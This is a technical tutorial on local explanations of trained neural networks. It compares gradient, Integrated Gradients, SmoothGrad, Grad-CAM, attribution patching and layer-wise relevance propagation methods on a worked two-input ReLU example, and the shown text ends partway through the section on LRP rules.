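# Local explanations of trained neural networks: gradients, backward propagation and surrogate models

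## What it means to explain one prediction of a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network maps each new input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, to one or more output numbers. A local explanation explains one of those outputs for one input. It is usually an attribution, which assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, a table column) a number for how much it contributed to the output. For images, people display these numbers as a heatmap over the picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where an attribution could show the doctor which part of the scan contributed to the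 recommendation.

Three families of methods produce such lists. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes by a very small amount. Propagation methods distribute the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, according to fixed rules. Surrogate methods run the network on many altered copies of the input and fit a simple, usually linear, model to the results.

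All three are local, unlike global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over all inputs. A global explanation can be misleading about a particular input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) give an example from drug discovery in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations. For each of 4,512 further compounds, they then computed how the predicted probability would change as the count of each of 142 molecular substructures increased. One of these substructures, the epoxide, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", as chemists would expect. For steroids containing an epoxide, however, nearly all the epoxide's values were slightly below zero, which agrees with the known immunity of steroids to this effect.

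A single network can be explained both globally and locally. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) adjusted the pixels of a blank image until the score for a class was high. This gave a global explanation, with one picture per class. For a local explanation, they computed a map for each photograph showing which of its pixels most affected the score.

The three families are also post hoc, meaning they apply to a network after training and leave it unchanged. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for such models in criminal justice and healthcare, on the ground that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices. That argument concerns which model to build, while post hoc methods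 address the narrower problem of explaining one output of a network that is already trained.

### Which number to explain

An attribution needs a single number to account for, and most networks produce several. An image classifier with n classes computes n scores, z_1 to z_n, often called logits. A final step, the softmax, then turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

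To find out why a network labelled a photograph "horse", one can explain the horse score or the horse probability. This looks like a clerical choice, but it can change the explanation completely. Simonyan and colleagues used the score for their class pictures, because one can also raise the probability of a class by lowering the scores of all the others. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mostly favour the probability. Their argument rests on the derivative of the softmax, which one can write as

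∂y_c/∂x = y_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i y_i ∂z_i/∂x)

The bracket compares the effect of a feature x on the score of class c with its average effect on all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel that raises every score equally may therefore have a large effect on z_c and none on y_c. Adding the same quantity to all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so two networks can give the same probabilities while the gradients of their scores differ widely.

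That is a weakness of the raw scores, but the probabilities have one too, because their gradients shrink towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas accept this and recommend the raw scores for methods affected by these shrinking gradients. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found in experiments that gradient methods behaved very differently on raw scores and probabilities, though the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. It argues that work on attribution often fails to distinguish the two.

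Language models complicate the choice further. Such a model writes one token at a time (a word or a fragment of a word), and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. The usual target is the log-probability of one token, or of a whole answer y given a prompt x, which is a sum over its tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as the single number to attribute. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, does the same when the user supplies a target text. The user also has to decide what counts as a feature. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Replacing only the token "Palm" would probably produce the name of a city that does not exist, so it makes more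 sense to treat the whole city name as one feature.

The model's own earlier tokens raise a subtler problem because they are both outputs and inputs. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured this effect on 120 factual questions. When every token was eligible for attribution, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of it and the question received 25%. These figures correctly describe what helped to predict the next token, but they don't show that the prompt hardly mattered. Someone who read them that way while tracing an invented fact in a summary could rule out the source document as the cause too early. Nguyen proposes stating in advance which score is being explained, what stays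 fixed and which features may receive attribution.

### From input to output and back

A very small network is enough to show the mechanics. It has two inputs and one hidden unit of the most common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate their method on a network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with one input. The output f is the smaller of 1 and x1 + x2, so it increases with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

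Running the network from input to output is called the forward pass. Here it computes z = 1 − x1 − x2, then h = ReLU(z), then f = 1 − h. At the input (2, 1), z is −2, so h is 0 and f is 1.

Back-propagation runs the other way and computes derivatives. It relies on the chain rule, by which the derivative of a sequence of steps is the product of the derivatives of the single steps:

∂f/∂x1 = (∂f/∂h) × (∂h/∂z) × (∂z/∂x1) = (−1) × (∂h/∂z) × (−1) = ∂h/∂z

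The middle factor is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. In a larger network, the procedure starts with the value 1 at the output and multiplies by each local derivative in turn as it works back to the input. Where a unit feeds several later units, the procedure adds the values passed back from each. This backward pass gives the derivatives for all input features at once, so Simonyan and colleagues could produce the map for a whole image in a single pass.

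| Input (x1, x2) | z | h | Output f | Slope in x1 and in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training uses the same algorithm, but it holds the input fixed and differentiates a measure of error with respect to the weights to find how to change them. An explanation holds the weights fixed and differentiates the output with respect to the input to find how the output would respond to a change in the input. With explicit weights, the example can be written as f = 1 − ReLU(1 − w1·x1 − w2·x2), where both weights equal 1. At (0.3, 0.2), the derivative of f with respect to the weight w1 is x1, or 0.3, while the derivative with respect to the input x1 is w1, or 1.

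A language model first looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and this lookup is not differentiable. Miglani and colleagues explain that gradient methods therefore stop at the embedding and combine the values computed for its entries into one number per token.

### Output that has levelled off

In the last row of the table, at (2, 1), the output has levelled off, so small changes to either input have no effect. Even a large change to one input may have no effect, since f(0, 1) and f(2, 0) are both still 1. Yet the inputs did produce the output, because the network returns 0 when both are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation and point out that it causes both methods that use the gradient and methods that remove one feature at a time to fail.

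Saying that the inputs "produced" the 1 implies a comparison with a case in which they are absent. The input that represents this absence is called the baseline. For an image it is often a black picture, and in the example it is (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues include the baseline in their definition of attribution. Given a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list (a_1, …, a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of feature i to F(x) relative to x′. They justify using a baseline by analogy with how people assign blame, which is by imagining the outcome without the cause.

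With a baseline in place one can ask the attributions to add up. This property is completeness:

a_1 + … + a_n = F(x) − F(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful. If a model sets an insurance premium 300 dollars above the baseline, a complete attribution divides those 300 dollars among the inputs. In the example, the two attributions must sum to 1.

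Many different lists of attributions satisfy this requirement, including (1/2, 1/2), (2/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and even (5, −4). The total also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where the output is already 1, the attributions for (2, 1) must sum to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a similar two-feature case that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

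An attribution can also add up exactly and still misdescribe the network. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network does. The US standards agency NIST (2021) calls it "explanation accuracy" and asks for explanations that correctly reflect how a system generates its output. An explanation can seem plausible to a person without being faithful. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recall a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright mark on many of the horse photographs. A heatmap centred on the animal would have seemed plausible but misdescribed the classifier. One common test, which checks whether the hottest point of the map falls on the object, would have penalised a faithful heatmap for highlighting the copyright mark.

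### What the person explaining can see

How much of this a person can compute depends on their access to the network. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main levels. Black-box access lets a person choose inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user does. As of January 2024, most outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems also had only this level of access, as far as was publicly known. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of candidate tokens that a commercial service may return along with the text. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the values inside the network during a forward pass) and the gradients. A model's developer has it, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. Gradient and propagation methods ordinarily need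 white-box access, while surrogate methods can work with black-box access.

Baehrens and colleagues ran into this limit early. They explained a prediction with the gradient of a class probability, but some classifiers, including the support vector machines then in wide use, returned only a label. So they fitted a substitute model that estimated the probabilities. They had the classifier label a set of data points and placed a small bell-shaped curve on each one. The estimated probability of a class at any location was the share of the curves' total height there that came from points with that label. They chose the width of the curves so that the substitute's labels differed from the classifier's as rarely as possible, then used the substitute's gradient as the explanation. When the task was to tell handwritten twos from eights, the labels differed on 2% of the test images. The procedure combines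 a fitted model with a gradient, two ideas that later work mostly developed separately.

They also saw that the first derivative is zero at the centre of a cluster of points, where the probability peaks, and proposed using second derivatives there. These reveal which feature matters but not whether to raise or lower it. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, as it is for the example network around (2, 1), the second derivatives are zero too. Wider curves can still detect a class boundary that is not too far away, but they give a coarser picture of the classifier.

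## The gradient view: importance as the slope of the network's output

Baehrens and colleagues had to fit a substitute model because their classifiers had no usable gradient. Anyone with white-box access to a neural network can compute its gradient directly. On the gradient view, this gradient is the explanation or the basis for one, and a feature matters to the extent that changing it slightly would change the output.

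Simonyan and colleagues argue for this by way of linear models, whose weights are easy to read. Suppose the score for class c were S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values. The size of each entry of w would then show how important its pixel is. A deep network's score is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

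This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and its weights are the gradient, an exact property of the network's function at that point. Computing the gradient doesn't require choosing altered inputs, drawing random samples or fitting anything, so two people who explain the same output of the same network get the same numbers. It takes one backward pass, however many features there are.

In a colour photograph each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. They used the resulting maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program must draw a box around an object. They had trained their network only on image labels, without boxes. They used the brightest and darkest parts of each map to start a colour-based segmentation, and drew the box around the result. Their error was 46.4%, compared with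 29.9% for the winner, which did train on boxes, and 50.0% for their own box-trained entry of the year before. The slopes therefore contain information about where the object is, although the segmentation also contributed to the result, and a map can highlight the object without being faithful.

### From slopes to contributions

A slope is not yet a contribution. In a linear model, feature i adds w_i·x_i to the output, so a large weight on a feature whose value is zero adds nothing. People who debug linear models therefore look at the products. Sundararajan and colleagues call the corresponding product for a network, gradient times input, a reasonable starting point:

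a_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

At (0.3, 0.2), where both slopes of the example network are 1, multiplying each slope by its input gives (0.3, 0.2), which sums to the output of 0.5. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes side effects of this multiplication on images. If black has the value 0, black pixels always receive 0, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. An edge in the photograph can also appear in the heatmap where the gradient has none, which makes the map look sharper than the explanation is.

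At (2, 1) the output is saturated, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues address this failure with a formal requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement even in their one-input version of the example.

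The plain gradient's zeros correctly describe how the output would respond to a small change, but they don't explain what produced the 1.

### Integrated Gradients

To answer that other question while still using only gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the slopes along the way from the baseline to the input. Their method is called Integrated Gradients:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

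In words: move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average the slope in feature i over the journey, and multiply by the distance that feature i has travelled. In the example, with the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, α) and their sum is 3α. The slope is 1 until 3α reaches 1, at α = 1/3, and 0 from there on. The average slope is therefore 1/3 for both features, and the attributions are

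IG = (2 × 1/3, 1 × 1/3) = (2/3, 1/3)

They sum to 1, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness demands. (Another baseline would mean another line and other numbers.)

The sum comes out right for any path, straight or not. Let γ(t) be a smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. By the chain rule,

dF/dt = Σ_i ∂F/∂x_i × dγ_i/dt

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). The integral of each term on the right is the attribution of one feature. Methods of this kind are called path methods. The other basic axioms follow about as quickly.

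| Axiom | Requirement | Why a path integral satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) | The chain rule, as above |
| Sensitivity(a) | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | By completeness, that feature gets the whole difference |
| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Its derivative is zero along the whole path |
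| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their attributions | Differentiation and integration both preserve weighted sums |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | The formula contains only derivatives of the function |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that linearity is useful when the outputs of several networks are combined in a weighted vote, because the explanation of the vote is then the weighted average of the separate explanations. Implementation invariance matters because training can produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues think attributions should be the same in such cases, a requirement that separates their approach from the propagation methods.

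Paths other than the straight line also satisfy these axioms. If x1 rises to 2 before x2 rises to 1, the output levels off before x2 starts to move, and the attributions are (1, 0). In the opposite order they are (0, 1). Both results satisfy everything in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on the grounds of simplicity and symmetry. Symmetry requires that two features receive equal attributions if they are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They presented Integrated Gradients as the only path method with this property.

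*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gave counterexamples to the proof's claim that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms, and Lerma and Lucas gave counterexamples to its argument from symmetry. The argument from symmetry fails because the symmetry condition applies only to features with equal values, and in the example the values are 2 and 1. A method could follow the straight line whenever the values are equal, take any other route when they differ, and still satisfy the condition.

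*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* repairs the uniqueness claim with four new sets of conditions. The set closest to the original considers only path methods in which no feature moves back towards its baseline. It requires symmetry and affine scale invariance, which means that attributions stay the same when, for example, a temperature input is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. Another set compares slopes. If one function rises at least as steeply in one feature as another function does in another feature, everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's attribution per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's. A third starts from products of powers, such as x1¹⁰⁰ × x2. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides this output between x1 and x2 in the ratio 100 to 1, matching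 their exponents, and a continuity condition extends the rule to other smooth functions.

The remaining characterisation includes proportionality, which requires each input's share to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. The example network depends only on x1 + x2, so its first input must get twice as much as its second. Completeness then leaves (2/3, 1/3) as the only possibility.

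The strength of this argument depends on whether one accepts the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of failed to distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. But proportionality comes from the economics of cost sharing, where the inputs might be dollars from several investors in one project, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that it looks more sensible there. In the example, either input alone would have brought the output to 1, which is a reasonable argument for equal shares. The same paper says a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. The integral is also undefined for some functions. For example, max(x1, x2) has no partial derivatives at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

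### The price of the integral

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1..m} ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each point requires its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, whose output is highly non-linear. The method therefore takes tens to hundreds of times as much computation as the plain gradient.

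Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, and if the sum is off, one adds steps. With 5 steps, the example yields (0.4, 0.2), which sums to 0.6 and is too low. The sum rises to 0.9 with 10 steps and 0.99 with 100.

The extra computation can be worthwhile when it helps expose faults in a network. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. They traced this to a design fault that made atoms of the same type contribute identically if they had the same number of each type of bond. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they seek, the word "charles" turned out to count as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

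### Noisy gradients and the cost of smoothing

Plain gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over regions that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues attributed this to slopes that change abruptly. When they altered an image by an amount too small to see, the network still classified it correctly, but the derivative for a single pixel varied widely along the way. ReLU networks are prone to this because they are piecewise linear. Each combination of active and inactive units has its own fixed slopes, and a tiny change in the input can switch some units and abruptly change the slopes.

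Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/n) × Σ_{k=1..n} ∇F(x + ε_k), where each ε_k is random noise with standard deviation σ

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 random images, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. They also left open the possibility that the scattered pixels accurately show what the network uses.

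In the example, smoothing gives both inputs a small nonzero score, whereas the plain gradient is zero in the flat region. The slope is 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, so the sum has to drop from 3 to below 1 to reach the sloping part. Independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each input gives the sum a standard deviation of √2, which makes the probability of such a drop about 0.079. With enough samples, SmoothGrad therefore gives (0.079, 0.079). The two scores are equal because the method averages slopes and does not multiply by the inputs, and they don't add up to the output. They also depend heavily on σ, a setting the plain gradient doesn't have. Halving the noise reduces them to about 0.002.

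Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add their own noise to the map, and puts that noise's share at up to 12.6%. Other methods add noise elsewhere or use none. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that add noise, like SmoothGrad, from methods that clean up the map by changing the backward pass.

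Grad-CAM gets a cleaner map by moving to a different layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of small images called feature maps. A feature map shows where in the photograph some pattern occurs. The last convolutional layers are a compromise, in that they respond to object parts instead of edges but still record location. For each feature map A^k, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions to get one weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

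α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_{i,j} ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Setting negative values to zero keeps only the regions that contribute positively to the class score. The calculation needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for these networks, but it separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers only the cat. In the ImageNet localisation test, boxes from Grad-CAM missed the object 56.5% of the time for the network's top guess, compared with 61.1% for boxes from pixel gradients on the same network. Grad-CAM still relies on the slope at one point. The example network has no convolutional layer, but one can treat its hidden unit h as a single-cell feature map. At (2, 1) the weight is −1 and the activation is 0, so the map is blank.

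Cleaner maps invite the question of what the cleaning removes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured it with the tools of signal processing. Any map can be broken down into coarse and fine patterns, and their "expected frequency" is the average fineness:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω, so a grainy map has a high EF. They argue that sharp bends in the network's function produce fine grain in its gradient. To test this, they replaced the ReLU with a rounded version, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows, and trained otherwise identical networks at several values of β. They used clothing images, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) at two sizes, with ten random starts for each dataset.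 On average, EF rose with β throughout, which means that much of the "noise" is a property of the function the network has learned.

If so, a method that removes the grain removes something real. Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate how much by an "explanation gap", the difference between the EF of the plain gradient and the EF of the method's map. Their averages over 1,000 Imagenette images, multiplied by 10,000, were:

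| Method | EF, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | EF, rounded network (β = 0.9) | Gap, rounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM each removed about a quarter of the fineness. Rounding the activation removed almost half with no gap, because the network had become smoother. But rounding the activation means training a different network, so it can't be used to explain an existing one. On two networks already trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods tested, 0.130 for a convolutional network and 0.041 for a vision transformer. SmoothGrad's gaps were 0.017 and 0.001.

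The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient scores a perfect 0 by definition, so anyone using the gap assumes that the gradient is the right thing to be faithful to. The gap also compares only the average fineness of two maps, which can match even when the maps highlight different places. Integrated Gradients can therefore have a tiny gap and still give a different answer from the gradient, as in the example, where it gives (2/3, 1/3) and the gradient gives (0, 0).

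### Gradients inside the network

The same derivatives can be computed for every internal activation, and researchers use them to find which components of a language model produce a behaviour. The direct way to find these components is activation patching, which runs the model on a prompt and on a variant, for instance with two names swapped, copies one component's activation from the variant into the original run, and measures how the output changes. Every component needs a separate forward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

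Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient:

estimated effect of n = (n(variant) − n(original))ᵀ × ∂L/∂n at the original

L is the output score of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct next token. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It applies gradient times input to internal activations, with the variant prompt as the baseline.

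It also inherits the saturation problem. In the example network, with (2, 1) as the original input and (0, 0) as the variant, copying the variant's h = 1 into the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to h is −1 and h changes by 1, so the estimate of −1 is exact. Copying the variant's z = 1, one step earlier in the network, has the same true effect, but the gradient with respect to z is 0 at z = −2, so the estimate is 0. With the two inputs swapped, the estimate for z is 3 and the true effect is 1.

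Kramár and colleagues found this failure in attention layers, where a softmax sets how much each token draws on the others and is often saturated. They fix it by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from there on, which adds less compute than two forward passes. Cancellation is a separate problem. A component can push the output one way directly and the other way through later layers, and when the two effects nearly balance, a small error in one can make the estimate far too small. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the estimates reduces this risk, but requires one backward pass per layer.

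Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error further downstream. With δ for the change in the activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the error is

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

They found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, and that the curvature of the component's own activation function hardly predicts it. Computing the leading term takes one additional backward pass. Across 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, the uncorrected error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error from 18% to 3% on a task where GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. The correction helped much less on the recall of facts, where the errors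 were largest, reducing them from 69% to 64% in one model and from 61% to 57% in another. It would do nothing for the example network, because a ReLU has no curvature away from its bend.

Integrated Gradients can also correct these estimates, but it needs a separate path for every component. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, even with only 10 steps, compared with 2 to 29 hours for their one-step correction. Relevance patching instead replaces the gradient with coefficients from the propagation family.

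Learning the errors from examples takes less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In a model with 9 billion parameters, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. A component also tends to have similar errors on different prompts. For factual recall, the kind of task on which the second-order correction had helped least, corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error in estimates of average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79%.

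It is hard to know whether the estimates are accurate for a given model without some exact measurements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated with measured effects in two models that control robots. In one, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to the direction named in an instruction, but activation patching measured a negative effect for those changes.

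Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to rank components, and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This catches overestimates but can miss components whose effects are underestimated. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, so a check of the top 20 would have missed it. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

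## The propagation view: the output score divided backwards, layer by layer

A gradient describes how the output would respond to a change in the input. On the propagation view, an explanation should instead account for the whole score the network produced, using the network's layers to divide it. The network's output is not a sum over pixels or words, so there is no obvious way to divide it among them directly. But each neuron applies a fixed function to a sum of weighted inputs, and a sum is easy to divide among its terms. One can therefore divide the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continue until the score reaches the input. The result depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes, so these methods generally lack implementation invariance.

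### Two early changes to the backward pass

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in 2013, and Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided back-propagation a year later. Neither method divides a score, but both replace the ordinary backward pass with one that follows different rules. As Shrikumar and colleagues explain, they differ from the gradient only in what happens at a ReLU. Let z be the input to the ReLU on the forward pass and s the signal that comes back to it from the output:

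- The gradient passes s on if z is positive, and otherwise passes 0.
- Deconvolution passes s on if s is positive, whatever z was.
- Guided back-propagation passes s on only if both are positive.

Discarding negative signals can hide features that matter. In the example network, h enters the output with a minus sign, so the signal reaching the hidden unit is −1. Both methods set it to zero for every input, including (0.3, 0.2), where the true slopes are 1. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, raise a more basic difficulty with deconvolution. Its pixel values are meant to form a pattern people can recognise, but have no defined meaning beyond that.

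### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave the backward signal a meaning. In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the signal is relevance, a share of the output score, and the relevance in every layer must add up to the output. To achieve this, each neuron j sends a message R_(i←j) to every neuron i that feeds it, under two conditions:

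Σ_i R_(i←j) = R_j (neuron j hands on everything it received)

R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j) (the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives)

This property is called conservation. It constrains the messages without fixing their sizes, and many poor explanations satisfy it. Montavon and colleagues mention one that assigns the whole score to the first pixel of every image. Bach and colleagues give a subtler example, which divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Every input's share then has the same sign as the score, even if its contribution had the opposite sign.

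Bach and colleagues choose the messages by looking at what each neuron contributed on the forward pass. Neuron i contributes z_ij = x_i·w_ij to neuron j, whose total is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias, a constant learned in training. The activation function g then turns the total into the output x_j = g(z_j). The basic propagation rule divides relevance in the same proportions:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

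If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, that input receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's own relevance. The activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

At (0.3, 0.2), the output neuron of the example computes 1 − h = 0.5. Its bias and hidden unit receive relevance equal to their contributions, 1 and −0.5. The hidden unit's total is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and its relevance of −0.5 is divided into −1 for the bias, 0.3 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. The relevances of the two biases cancel, so those of the inputs add up to the whole score.

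Gradient times input gave the same numbers, and for ReLU networks it always does. To see why, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a coefficient, R_j = x_j·c_j. For a ReLU, x_j / z_j is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, which is also its slope g′(z_j). The basic rule then becomes

R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j) × x_j·c_j = x_i × Σ_j w_ij·g′(z_j)·c_j

The sum on the right is the chain rule, so c_i is the derivative of the output with respect to x_i. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reported this equivalence for networks with piecewise linear activations. Bach and colleagues had presented their method as independent of derivatives, but its simplest form computes a familiar derivative for the most common networks.

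It therefore fails at saturation too. At (2, 1) the hidden unit is 0 and the output is 1 − 0, which comes entirely from the bias, so the bias absorbs the whole score and the inputs get (0, 0). In general, a neuron's inputs receive only the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of its relevance. The score is still conserved if one counts the bias as an extra neuron, but crediting the output bias is a poor answer to someone asking about the inputs.

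Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the inputs if necessary. Dividing it equally at each neuron changes the result from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.25). The output neuron passes its full relevance of 1 to the hidden unit. There, the inputs contribute −2 and −1 and the bias contributes 1, for a total of −2, so their shares are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Each input then receives half of the bias's −0.5. This satisfies completeness, but the equal division is a convention.

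### Rules for unstable neurons

The basic rule has another weakness. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, which nearly cancel. Its total is 0.01, so the shares are 500 and −499 times the neuron's relevance. They add up correctly and are useless as an explanation. LRP has several propagation rules to deal with this:

Epsilon rule: R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) × R_j

Alpha-beta rule: R_(i←j) = (α·z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ − β·z_ij⁻/z_j⁻) × R_j, with α − β = 1

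Gamma rule: R_(i←j) = x_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k(w_kj + γw_kj⁺) × R_j

In the alpha-beta rule, z⁺ and z⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative contributions, totalled separately in the denominators. (The 2015 paper writes the same rule with α + β = 1 and the opposite sign for β.) In the gamma rule, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum in the denominator includes the bias. For the neuron above, with no bias, the rules give:

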